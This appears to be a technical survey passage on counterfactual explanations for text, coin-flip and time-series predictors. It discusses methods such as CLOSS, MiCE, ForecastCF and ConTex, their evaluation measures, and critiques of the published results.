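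Much of the disagreement concerns restrictions that a second network has learnt. Readers can allow for stated limits, such as freezing the latest input or keeping sales between 0 and 6, but they can't read a decoder's restrictions in the same way. Anyone who uses a generator should therefore run the search twice, once with only the stated limits and once with the generator as well, and compare the edits. In the example with the simple decoder, the search without the decoder changes the latest input most, and the search with it changes the oldest most. The first result describes the predictor's sensitivity, and the second shows a history with a familiar shape that would have produced the target forecast. A shop manager could use the second for planning, provided nobody presents its large early changes as evidence that the predictor gives most weight to early sales.

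## Searching over words and other discrete inputs

Sales and heart rates are numbers, so a search can raise one of them by 0.1. Many sequences consist of symbols instead, such as the words of a review or the diagnosis codes in a hospital record. A neural predictor looks up each symbol in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its *embedding*. A gradient step can change those numbers, but the new list usually matches no entry in the table, so it corresponds to no actual word or code.

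Numbering diagnosis codes doesn't let an optimiser adjust them gradually, because if 41 stands for a fracture and 42 for an infection, 41.3 means nothing. Trying every alternative is practical only for short sequences with few possible symbols. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million ways to replace one word and about 475 billion ways to replace two.

### Three words in two dimensions

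Suppose a classifier takes the review "The film was dull" as input. It adds the two numbers in the last word's embedding and labels the review positive if the sum is at least 4. The vocabulary for that position has three words.

| Word | Embedding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (0, 0) | 0 | negative |
| long | (4, −1) | 3 | negative |
| gripping | (8, 4) | 12 | positive |

The gradient of the score is $(1, 1)$, so each step of size 1 adds 1 to both numbers.

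| Steps | Vector | Score of vector | Nearest word | Score of that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | dull | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | dull | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | long | 3 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | 8 | gripping | 12 |

The label flips after two steps, so a search for the first valid output would stop there. Rounding to the nearest word then gives "dull" again, which undoes the change. After a third step the vector scores 6, but it rounds to "long", which is still negative. Only the fourth step rounds to a word that flips the label. Rounding after every step is worse, because the search returns to $(0, 0)$ each time and never leaves "dull".

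The gradient can also rank the real words directly. The estimated effect of a swap is

$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_e f$$

which gives 3 for "long" and 12 for "gripping". These estimates are exact only because the classifier is linear.

Each word has a region of vectors that round to it, and the output can change within that region, as it does here between $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how large this effect can be in the language model GPT-2. They froze the model and tuned a *continuous prompt*, a short run of adjustable vectors placed before the text, so that the model would perform a classification task. A penalty also pulled the prompt towards the embeddings of an unrelated text, such as a line of program code or the instructions for a different task.

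They tried 62 such texts on five tasks. In four of the tasks, the tuned prompts rounded to text that overlapped with the unrelated text by at least 94 per cent on average, and lost no more than 2 per cent of their accuracy. The average loss was about 1.5 per cent whether the prompts rounded to unrelated text or to a correct description of the task. On one sentiment task, the loss fell from 1.2 per cent in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2 per cent in the largest.

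Khashabi and colleagues showed that the rounded text may have nothing to do with the effect of the vectors, so anyone who rounds a result should run the predictor again on the actual words. They steered their prompts towards misleading text on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary search would produce such text.

### Mixing words

A second approach makes the choice of word continuous. The input becomes a weighted average of real embeddings, and the search adjusts the weights through unrestricted numbers $a_i$:

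$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)}, \qquad e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how evenly they are spread, and lowering it pushes the largest weight towards 1.

This keeps the vector among the real words but does not remove the rounding problem. If the search mixes only "dull" and "gripping", the score is 12 times the weight on "gripping", so the label flips at a weight of one third, while "dull" still has the larger weight. Halving the temperature at that point changes the weights from 2/3 and 1/3 to 4/5 and 1/5, which lowers the score from 4 to 2.4. The search therefore has to continue as the temperature falls, until a word that works has nearly all the weight. If the temperature falls too early, the weights settle near 0 and 1, their gradients vanish and the search can no longer switch words.

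### Latent optimisation followed by real substitutions

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, use the altered embeddings only to suggest words. Their method, CLOSS, explains classifiers built on pre-trained language models and works on tokens, which are words or parts of words.

1. Optimise the embeddings of the whole text towards the target class for 30 updates, with a penalty on absolute distance, and save every intermediate version.
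2. Pass each version through the classifier's own encoder and then through a layer that scores every token in the vocabulary for every position. From each version, take the best new token for each position, which gives 30 candidates per position.
3. Use the gradient to select the most influential positions, up to 15 per cent of the text.
4. Run the classifier on random combinations of substitutions, and estimate how much each one adds to a combination.
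5. Build the counterfactual one substitution at a time, keeping the 15 best partial versions, until the label flips or the edit reaches the 15 per cent limit.

Fine-tuning has altered the encoder, so the original language model's scoring layer no longer fits it. Pope and Fern retrain that layer on the texts they want to explain, which takes little time for 1,000 texts.

The estimate in the fourth step is a *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory of what one player contributes to a team. For a substitution $s$ it is

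$$SV(s) = \text{average of } V(L) \text{ with } s \;-\; \text{average of } V(L) \text{ without } s$$

where $L$ is a combination of substitutions and $V(L)$ is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the target. If combinations containing "gripping" raise the score by 0.5 on average and the others raise it by 0.2, the value of "gripping" is 0.3. Each combination contains half as many substitutions as the limit allows. With a limit of eight changes there are 240 candidates, and each run tests four of them, so 300 runs test every candidate five times on average. The number of runs stays at 300 for longer texts, because each run then tests more candidates.

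The classifier scores real tokens from the fourth step onwards, so no vector needs rounding at the end. The figures below are for film reviews of up to 100 words and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. Perplexity measures how unlikely the edited text is according to GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural text. HotFlip is an older method that ranks swaps by the gradient estimate given above. Pope and Fern tuned it for this comparison.

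| Method | Failed searches (%) | Tokens changed (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2 | 3.1 | 72 |
| CLOSS without latent optimisation | 7.3 | 3.3 | 63 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4 | 5.7 | 85 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1 | 5.1 | 122 |

Most searches succeed even without latent optimisation, and the text is then more natural. Optimising the embeddings flips more labels but can move the embeddings to places where the language model suggests odd words. Estimating how substitutions work together reduces the failure rate more than this optimisation does. On a second task, deciding whether a passage answers a question, HotFlip failed slightly less often than CLOSS but again produced less natural text. Eight people ranked edited reviews by grammar, giving CLOSS an average rank of 1.54 and HotFlip 2.50, where 1 is best.

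The edits suggested what the classifiers relied on. CLOSS often flipped a review's predicted label by changing one or two sentiment words, even though the rest of the review still supported the original label. In the question task, replacing a few words shared by the question and passage often made the classifier reject the passage. CLOSS cannot insert or delete words, and it sometimes turned a sentiment phrase into a non-word, which Pope and Fern suggest was a substitute for deleting it.

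### Gradients that choose where to edit

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) introduce MiCE, which uses gradients only to find the important words and has a separate language model, T5, write the new ones. They first train T5 as an editor by hiding the words with the largest gradients, putting the label in front of the text, and having T5 restore the hidden words.

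To explain a prediction, the method again hides the most important words, but puts the desired label in front. The editor generates 15 ways to fill the gaps, and the fixed classifier scores each one. The method uses binary search to look for the smallest share of words it can hide and still flip the label. If no version flips it, the three best versions go into another round.

When trained with the classifier's own predictions as labels, MiCE flipped the classifier's prediction on all 5,000 film reviews, changing an average of 17.3 per cent of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, it flipped 91.5 per cent of predictions, with an average edit of 33.1 per cent. When Ross and colleagues hid random words while training the editor, MiCE still flipped the prediction on every film review, but the average edit grew to 25.7 per cent. Removing the labels from both stages increased it to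 36.9 per cent.

Much of the result therefore comes from the editor's knowledge of the labels, which creates the same tension between plausibility and faithfulness as with any learned generator. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough. Restoring the original words one at a time would show whether it was.

MiCE nevertheless exposed a fault in the classifier that its editor is unlikely to have created. Changing the rating at the end of one glowing review from 7/10 to 4/10 turned the prediction negative, although all the praise remained. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews with very small edits to find the words that MiCE removed or inserted more often than their frequency would suggest. Ratings such as 4/10 and 10/10 ranked high among these words. The classifier had evidently learnt to use the score as a shortcut, at least in some reviews.

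On 76 reviews that people had also rewritten, MiCE's edits were similar in size to the human edits but changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed. The search is slow, taking about 15 seconds per review, because each round after the first can require 180 proposed texts and 180 runs of the classifier.

### Using edits to test attribution methods

A common check on attribution scores is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) argue in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that this check is unreliable for models that predict the next word. Unlike models trained to fill gaps in text, these models have seen mostly complete text, so deleting words may change the prediction because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what those words contributed.

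They therefore replace the deleted words with others that keep the text fluent. The predictor is Gemma-2b, a language model that gives its classification as the next word after the text. An attribution method picks the 10 per cent of tokens that most favour the predicted label over the runner-up, and a second language model rewrites those tokens to fit the runner-up label. If the prediction doesn't flip, they raise the share by 10 percentage points at a time, up to 50 per cent. They consider an attribution method more faithful if fewer tokens have to be rewritten to flip the prediction.

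Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the edited texts were normal by calculating the likelihood of each one under the predictor. They flagged any text less likely than 99 per cent of the originals. For a version of Gemma trained to follow general instructions, they flagged 20 to 81 per cent of film-review sentences when the picked words were deleted, depending on which method had picked them, and at least 97 per cent when the words were replaced with a marker for an unknown word. They flagged 1 to 11 per cent of the fluent rewrites.

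Hardly any text was flagged for a version fine-tuned on the task, even when words were missing. The damaged text may still have been unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to unusual text.

The choice of replacement also affected which attribution method ranked highest. With the instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed well across three editors but poorly across the cruder replacements. The table shows the average percentage of tokens hidden in film-review sentences with the smallest editor.

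| Attribution method | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Effect of removing each token | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 44.8 |

Gradient size, which MiCE also uses to choose words, did best on the fine-tuned model. KernelSHAP fits a simple model to many altered inputs, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an empty input. Neither was clearly better than random on the fine-tuned model, although Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the path for integrated gradients. With the instruction-tuned model, every method was close to random, and on news articles none consistently beat random.

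The test has its own bias because the editor receives the target label. It can flip a prediction by replacing a neutral word with a strong one, so a position may count as important even if its original word contributed little. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit the predictor's shortcuts. Their protocol tests attribution scores, whereas other researchers edit prompts to check the explanations that language models write about themselves.

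### Prefixes for a predictor with a known ideal

With ordinary text, nobody knows what the best possible predictor would do. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, avoid this problem by using coin flips. They trained LSTMs and transformers on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the ideal forecast for heads is

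$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

They then froze the networks and searched for a prefix of six inputs that would make the network predict flips of a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads. Under the formula, six real flips cannot do this perfectly. Six tails give a forecast of 0.125, and five tails and a head give 0.25. Later flips also move the forecast, though the right answer stays at 0.2. One more head after the second prefix, for example, raises it to 0.33. A long enough run of real flips could bring the forecast as close to 0.2 as desired and hold it there.

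Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 real prefixes of six coin flips and three kinds of continuous prefix. The first kind used weighted mixtures of heads and tails, as in the relaxation above. The second replaced each flip with any two numbers, and the third tuned six vectors directly in the network's 128-dimensional embedding space. Only the third kind, called a soft prefix, reached ideal performance, and it did so in both types of network. They tuned it on sequences of 50 flips, but it still worked well on sequences of 200. Its six vectors put the network into a state that no six real flips could produce.

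Soft prefixes also fell short on a second target, an even mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and one with 0.8. No run of flips can make an ideal predictor trained on random coins represent this mixture, because its distribution over possible coins always has a single peak. Soft prefixes improved the trained networks' predictions, but even 25 vectors did not make them ideal, whereas adjusting the weights did. The search failed in this case because of what the network had learnt.

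The results for untrained networks are a bigger problem for using continuous inputs as evidence. A soft prefix made a transformer with random weights predict the two-coin mixture quite well, and random coins almost ideally, although performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips. It had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. The transformer had learnt nothing about coins, so the information must have come from tuning the prefix. A successful continuous prefix therefore shows what a network's circuitry can do with unusual inputs, not necessarily what it learnt in training. Running the same search on an untrained copy is a useful control, because if that also succeeds, the original result is little evidence of what training taught the network.

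Limiting the search to real symbols removes the impossible inputs, but the best prefix can still mislead a reader. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) consider a predictor trained on two coins, with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.7, and seek a prefix that makes it predict the 0.7 coin. Each head multiplies the odds of that coin by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. Five heads give odds of 525 to 1, while four heads and a tail give only 56 to 1. The best prefix is therefore all heads, although the 0.7 coin produces five heads in a row only 17 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the prefix might think the target was a coin that always lands heads. To interpret the prefix correctly, they would need to know the training data, which outsiders seldom do.

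Wenliang and colleagues also tested language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3 on film reviews, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write many candidate prompts, and measured which prompt made positive or negative reviews easiest to predict. The sentiment of the best prompt varied with the model and did not always match that of the reviews. The comparison seldom identified the best prompt with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time. These prompts were ordinary readable text, so a prompt's meaning may not explain its effect even when the prompt is readable.

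GPT-2 and Gemma-3 are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the figures may not hold for those models. The gradient methods in this section need access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use them to test closed commercial models.

### Event records and real cases

A search can retrieve a real sequence with the other outcome instead of inventing one. *HypperSteer* (Wang and Ma, 2020) combines this with editing by hand. Its example is an LSTM that reads the first 48 hours of a hospital stay, with 37 measurements at each time step, and predicts whether the patient will survive. The user drags a bar to change a measurement at a chosen time and runs the network again. The tool also searches more than 14,000 patients and lists the most similar ones from the other outcome class.

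A retrieved patient record is realistic because it comes from real data, but it may differ from the original in many ways, so the differences need to be checked one at a time, like any other edits.

Wang and Ma also varied one measurement, labelled "Joint Fluid", for everyone in the "dead" class. Values between 0 and 15 in the last two time steps brought the predicted risk below the threshold for groups that made up 74 per cent of the class. They multiplied this by 95 per cent, the confidence level of their average curves, and concluded that a new patient would have about a 70 per cent chance of changing from dead to alive under the network's guidance. The calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because the confidence level describes the average curves rather than how often patients would be saved, and lowering a patient's predicted risk doesn't mean curing them. One of their example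 patients had no joint-fluid entry, so adding a value would also add a test that nobody ordered. The network may be responding to the presence of the test as much as to its result.

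## Checking the result: measures and published tests

An altered history may bring only nine of twelve forecast days into the target band, and ForecastCF returns its last attempt even if the search ran out of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore score the forecast with the validity ratio and the stepwise validity AUC. They also score the changes to the history, using proximity and compactness.

### The four measures

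Suppose a test produces $K$ altered histories, each with $d$ past steps and a forecast of $T$ steps. Let $v_{k,t}$ be 1 if step $t$ of forecast $k$ lies inside its band and 0 if it does not. The *validity ratio* is the average share of forecast steps that meet the target:

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{k,t}$$

The *stepwise validity AUC* scores how far into the horizon the forecasts meet the target without a break. If $r_k$ is the number of steps before forecast $k$ first leaves the band, then

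$$\text{S-AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k}{T}$$

AUC is the area under a curve that shows, for each $t$, the share of forecasts that stay inside the band for at least the first $t$ steps. It equals the average of $r_k/T$. Wang and colleagues' printed definition instead counts forecasts with exactly $t$ unbroken steps. Under that definition, the area could be no larger than about $1/T$, or 0.018 for a 56-day horizon. They report scores of up to 0.98 for that horizon, so they must have computed the version with "at least".

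*Proximity* is the average straight-line distance between the original and the altered history, so lower is closer. *Compactness* is the average share of past steps that stay within a tolerance $\tau$ of their recorded values:

$$\text{Proximity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|x_k - x'_k\|, \qquad \text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|x_{k,i}-x'_{k,i}|\le\tau\,\big]$$

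In a made-up test with two shops, the band runs from 10 to 12 on each of four forecast days, and the tolerance is 0.5.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | 8, 9, 7, 8, 10 | 6, 7, 6, 8, 7 |
| Altered history | 8, 9, 7, 11, 14 | 7, 8, 7, 9, 7 |
| New forecast | 10.5, 11.2, 9.6, 11.0 | 9.4, 10.3, 10.9, 11.5 |
| Forecast days inside the band | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Days before the first miss | 2 | 0 |
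| Distance | $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ | $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$ |
| Past days left unchanged | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The validity ratio is 0.75, the stepwise AUC is $(2/4 + 0)/2 = 0.25$, proximity is 3.5 and compactness is 0.4. Shop B scores zero on the stepwise measure because its only miss comes on the first day. If the miss had come on the last day, shop B would have scored 0.75 and the stepwise AUC would have been 0.625, but the validity ratio would have been the same.

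Neither shop has a forecast that lies entirely inside the band, so a user who needs all four days has no counterfactual history, despite a ratio of 0.75. The share of forecasts that lie entirely inside the band is therefore a useful fifth number. Voets and colleagues checked how often forecasts from unaltered histories already fell inside a flat band in the middle of the usual range. Half of all forecast steps did so, both for electricity use and for series from the M4 forecasting competition. The whole forecast fell inside the band for 49 per cent of the M4 histories but only 29 per cent of the electricity histories.

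Proximity depends on the scale of the data and the length of the history. Moving every input by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.84 over 70 days and 1.30 over 168, so distances are not comparable between datasets or between papers with different set-ups.

### The 2023 test of ForecastCF

Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF on six datasets: monthly banking series, daily cash machine withdrawals (the NN5 dataset), monthly tourism figures, monthly financial series, share prices of S&P 500 companies, and hourly blood pressure from cardiovascular patients. For each dataset they trained a GRU, a WaveNet, an encoder-decoder network called Seq2seq, and N-Beats, which consists of stacks of fully connected layers.

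They compared the search with two simple baselines. The first, a shift, multiplies the whole history by a factor based on the requested change. The second searches the training data for the recorded continuation closest to the middle of the band and returns the real history that preceded it. The table shows the GRU's results.

| Data | Horizon | Ratio, ForecastCF | Ratio, retrieval | Ratio, shift | Distance, ForecastCF | Distance, shift |
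|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 12 months | 0.781 | 0.474 | 0.506 | 0.171 | 0.265 |
| Cash machines | 56 days | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.699 | 0.503 | 0.384 |
| Tourism | 24 months | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.725 | 0.323 | 0.472 |
| Finance | 18 months | 0.832 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.172 | 0.424 |
| Share prices | 60 days | 0.688 | 0.276 | 0.339 | 0.660 | 0.999 |
| Blood pressure | 8 hours | 0.941 | 0.639 | 0.550 | 0.153 | 0.264 |

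ForecastCF had the highest validity ratio, stepwise AUC and compactness in all 24 combinations of dataset and network. It stayed closest to the original history in 16 of them, while the shift was closer in the other eight. Retrieved histories were much further away, at distances of 1.27 to 3.45, as expected from a baseline that ignores the original history.

The two validity scores can differ widely. On share prices, the GRU's forecasts met the target on 69 per cent of days, but the stepwise AUC was 0.338, so on average they first left the band about a third of the way through the horizon. With WaveNet, ForecastCF reached 0.933 and 0.857 on the same data, even though that network's forecasts were off by more than nine times the average daily price change. High validity means that the search can steer a network to the target, but is not evidence that the network forecasts well.

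Wang and colleagues also lengthened the horizon step by step. Both validity scores rose on the banking and blood pressure data, fell beyond 15 days on share prices, and changed little on the other datasets. Distances mostly grew and compactness fell. They interpret this as a trade-off between validity and closeness, but part of the pattern may come from the set-up. They make the history a fixed multiple of the horizon, so if they kept that rule here, a longer horizon gave the search more inputs to change and added more terms to the distance.

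Wide bands and requests for little change gave the best scores, except on compactness, which was lowest at a medium width, with $fr$ near 1. In the main test, Wang and colleagues chose $fr$ by trial for each dataset, so the validity ratios partly reflect how wide they made the bands.

### What the baselines add

A uniform shift raises or lowers the whole history by the same amount, regardless of the order of events. If such a shift does as well as the search, the result shows that the predictor responds to the general level of the inputs, but it does not show which days matter. This can happen even when the search works perfectly. In the three-input example, Adam raised every input by 1.5, which is the uniform shift that reaches the target.

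Retrieving a real history from the data shows whether the target forecast is already represented there. If a real history gives the desired forecast, the search is useful only if its result is better in some other way, such as requiring fewer changes. If no real history comes close, the altered history is probably unlike the training data, and its forecast deserves less trust.

The 2023 tables lack an even simpler baseline, the unaltered history. With Seq2seq on the cash-machine data, ForecastCF reached a ratio of 0.995 while leaving 97.9 per cent of past steps unchanged, at an average distance of 0.012 from the original histories. The shift baseline reached 0.939 and the retrieval baseline 0.974. Most of the original forecasts probably lay inside the band before the search began. Scoring the unaltered histories would have shown how much of the 0.995 came from the search.

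### A learned generator in place of the search

ForecastCF starts a new search for every history. ConTex, the method of Voets and colleagues, instead trains a *learned generator* once and uses it for all of them. The generator receives the history, the current forecast, and the centre, width and slope of the target band. For each past step it outputs a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which controls whether to change that step, and a signed strength $s_i$, which controls by how much:

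$$x'_i = x_i + m_i s_i$$

A mask value of 0.9 and a strength of 2 raise an input by 1.8. During training, the fixed predictor makes a new forecast from the altered history, and the loss measures the difference between that forecast and the target. Backpropagation carries the error through the predictor, as in an ordinary search, but then continues into the generator to update its weights. After training on many histories and targets, the generator needs only one forward pass for a new case.

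The loss adds two penalties to the target terms described earlier. One is the average absolute change to the history. The other acts on the mask:

$$\frac{\|m\|_1}{\|m\|_2} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i(1-m_i)$$

For a history of four days, the mask $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ has a penalty of 1, because the penalty's first term is 1 and its second is 0. The mask $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ has the same sum but a penalty of 2.19. The penalty is therefore lower for a few clear edits than for many faint ones.

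Voets and colleagues plot the mask as a heat map and interpret it as showing how relevant each past step is to reaching the target. The mask highlighted a few recent steps on smooth M4 series and spread over much of the history on the noisier cash-machine data. But the mask also depends on the weight of its penalty, which was 0.40 for M4 and 0.02 for the cash machines, so some of the contrast between the heat maps may come from that choice. A generator also learns edits that work across many cases, so a smaller edit may exist for any particular history.

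### ForecastCF on externally set targets

Voets and colleagues compared ConTex with ForecastCF on four datasets: the cash-machine series, hourly electricity use, monthly tourism and daily M4 series. They used four forecasters that Wang and colleagues had not tested: the linear model DLinear, the fully connected networks N-HiTS and TiDE, and the transformer PatchTST. They used the fixed, percentile-based bands described earlier.

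They also adapted both baselines. The shift baseline now adds a constant so that the mean of the history matches the target level. The retrieval baseline runs the forecaster on every training history, keeps those whose forecasts have the most steps inside the band, and returns the one nearest to the original. The table averages their results over the 16 combinations of dataset and forecaster.

| Method | Validity ratio | Stepwise validity AUC |
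|---|---|---|
| ForecastCF | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Shift | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Retrieval | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| ConTex | 0.91 | 0.82 |

ConTex beat ForecastCF on both scores in all 16 combinations. Even the plain shift had a higher validity ratio than ForecastCF in all 16. ConTex had a higher validity ratio than retrieval in only eight, so the "16 of 16" in the paper's introduction refers only to the comparison with ForecastCF. The paper's text gives average stepwise scores of 0.830 for ConTex and 0.677 for retrieval, a gain of 22.6 per cent, but the individual results in its table average 0.820 and 0.725, a gain of about 13 per cent.

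The largest contrasts appear on the cash-machine data. With N-HiTS, ForecastCF's validity ratio was 0.519 ± 0.117 and ConTex's was 0.971 ± 0.026. In the 2023 test, ForecastCF scored between 0.995 and 1.000 on the same collection of series. Several differences between the tests could explain the drop.

- *Targets.* ForecastCF no longer had bands built around each history's own median, and the fixed bands went as far as the 95th percentile. Its validity fell markedly as the targets became rarer, especially for flat bands, while ConTex's stayed stable.
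- *Models and data.* The forecasters were different, and they received 168 past days instead of 70.
- *Tuning.* Voets and colleagues designed ConTex's architecture on the cash-machine data with N-HiTS, the very combination behind the 0.971. They then adjusted its penalties, learning rate and dropout for each dataset. For ForecastCF they mention adding early stopping.

The spread of ForecastCF's results across seeds (0.117 here and up to 0.270 elsewhere) is also hard to understand, because a search that starts from the recorded history should not depend on the seed. A random starting point, dropout, or averaging over easy and hard targets could each cause it.

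ForecastCF's old step limit probably did not cause its failures. A hundred updates of 0.001 would allow a distance of about 1.3 over 168 days, but its average distance was 4.13. Voets and colleagues evidently used larger updates or more of them, unless they scaled the data differently. They were comparing their own method with a rival's, so an independent test that tuned both equally would be more convincing.

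The difference in speed is less doubtful. At the hardest flat target, ForecastCF needed about 108 seconds per history and ConTex about 0.007. Training the generator on the cash-machine data took 51 minutes, plus 21 minutes of validation. In that time, ForecastCF could search about 40 histories at 108 seconds each, or about 270 at 16 seconds each, its average for the target it reached fastest. There is therefore little reason to train a generator to explain only a few forecasts.

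### Small changes and missed targets

ForecastCF made the smallest changes in all 16 combinations. Voets and colleagues caution that distance is meaningful only among valid results. They are right, because a method that returned every history unchanged would have a perfect proximity of 0 and a perfect compactness of 1.

Their ablation, which removed parts of ConTex one at a time, gives a less extreme example. Without the part that encodes the target, ConTex's average distance on the cash-machine data fell from 15.98 to 7.69, and its compactness rose from 0.447 to 0.679. Both measures improved because the generator no longer had information about the target, but the validity ratio dropped from 0.971 to 0.346. On the tourism data, the same change left 93 per cent of past steps untouched and brought only 14 per cent of forecast steps into the band.

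Separating the mask from the strength can also reduce validity. When Voets and colleagues let the generator output the change directly, validity on the cash-machine data rose to 0.998 and compactness fell to 0.340. On the tourism data, removing the separation lowered validity as well, from 0.764 to 0.666.

Voets and colleagues also varied the penalty weights, which allows a fairer comparison because it shows how ConTex performs when it has to make smaller changes. The results below are for the cash-machine data and N-HiTS, listed in order of distance.

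| Method | Distance | Validity ratio | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastCF | 4.13 | 0.519 | 0.366 |
| ConTex, strong penalty on squared changes | 5.89 | 0.603 | 0.067 |
| ConTex, strong penalty on absolute changes | 11.81 | 0.664 | 0.764 |
| Shift | 12.96 | 0.648 | 0.031 |
| Retrieval | 14.61 | 0.914 | 0.041 |
| ConTex, standard penalties | 15.98 | 0.971 | 0.447 |

ConTex's lead over ForecastCF, the gap between 0.519 and 0.971, shrinks to 0.084 when ConTex has to stay nearly as close to the original history. Its edits are still 43 per cent larger than ForecastCF's. The standard version of ConTex moves further from the original than a real history retrieved from the training data, but it leaves 45 per cent of past days unchanged, compared with 4 per cent for retrieval, which makes the result much easier to read.

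Averaging distances over valid results only biases the comparison towards methods that fail on hard cases. Suppose one method solves only ten easy cases, each at a distance of 1. A second method solves the same ten at the same distance, and ten hard ones at a distance of 5. The first averages 1 and the second averages 3, although the second is at least as good on every case. To avoid this bias, a test can compare distances on the cases that all methods solve, and report separately how many cases each method solves.

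### A generator that learns from success and failure

ConTex needs gradients from the predictor during training. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* describes a generator that needs only a classifier's predicted labels. An actor network receives the series' latent code from an autoencoder, along with the current and desired classes, and proposes a new code. The decoder turns the new code into a series, which the classifier labels. The reward is 1 if the label matches the desired class and 0 otherwise.

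A reward of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so another network, the critic, learns to predict the reward for each proposal. The actor then follows the critic's gradient, with a penalty on the distance between the decoded series and the original. The resulting edits therefore reflect the classifier, the critic's approximation of it, and the kinds of series the decoder tends to produce.

On 13 public datasets, the method changed the label for 80 to 100 per cent of series, averaging 95 per cent. Two of the per-case methods, TimeX and Info-CELS, often came close to 100 per cent but fell below 70 on some datasets. Glacier's success rate ranged from high to zero. The generator changed the series more in total than the searches that edit it directly, because decoding spreads a change over many steps, but its largest change to any single step was similar to theirs.

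Three outlier detectors rated its series as relatively normal, but this comparison favours any method whose decoder learnt from the detectors' training data. The per-case searches finished sooner on the small datasets because the generator had to be trained first, but the generator took the least total time on the largest ones.

A second version was trained without replay, the practice of storing past proposals and learning from them again. Its success rates ranged more widely, from 50 to 99 per cent. Distances among the valid results hardly changed, but the outlier scores got clearly worse. In this case, checking only validity and distance would have missed most of the damage.

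### Measures from the wider field

In their survey of counterfactuals for time-series classifiers, Schlegel and Seidl sort the methods into six families. Optimisation methods, like the 2017 method, adjust values directly. Evolutionary methods breed and select candidates, and instance-based methods use real examples. Latent-space methods edit a compressed code, segment-based methods change whole stretches of the series, and hybrids combine several of these approaches.

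Many classification methods reportedly achieve success rates near 100 per cent, so validity seldom distinguishes them. Validity varies more in forecasting, where ForecastCF's ratios ranged from 0.32 to 1.00 across the two tests. Changing a classifier's output means flipping one label, whereas in forecasting a single altered history may have to bring 96 predicted steps into the target band.

Classification methods differ mainly in where their changes fall. In Schlegel and Seidl's comparisons, evolutionary methods altered as little as 10 per cent of a series, whereas unconstrained optimisation could alter more than 70 per cent by tiny amounts. They rate the optimisation family high on validity, low on sparsity and low to medium on realism. They based these ratings on published results and their own judgement, not on a common experiment.

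They also point out that straight-line distance ignores how a change is spread over time. Shifting one segment once can give the same distance as adding fast noise throughout, but the shift is much easier to interpret. Compactness does not fully solve this, since five changed days count the same whether they fall in one week or are scattered over a year. Counting the separate stretches of change would distinguish these two cases.

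Straight-line distance exaggerates small delays, so the survey suggests dynamic time warping, which stretches or shrinks series in time before comparing them. If a spike moves one step later, from $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, the straight-line distance is 1.41 and the warped distance is 0. Warping suits a heartbeat that comes slightly late, but not a sales promotion whose exact day matters.

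To make comparisons easier, Schlegel and Seidl built a shared library, CFTS, with methods from all six families. It measures validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, as well as the variety among several counterfactuals for the same series and stability under small disturbances. Its PyPI page, *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for time-series models (Wachter, Native-Guide, etc.)*, lists pre-trained classifiers for car-sensor data and spoken Arabic digits, so users can try the methods without training a model. CFTS covers classification and does not yet include generators trained by reward.

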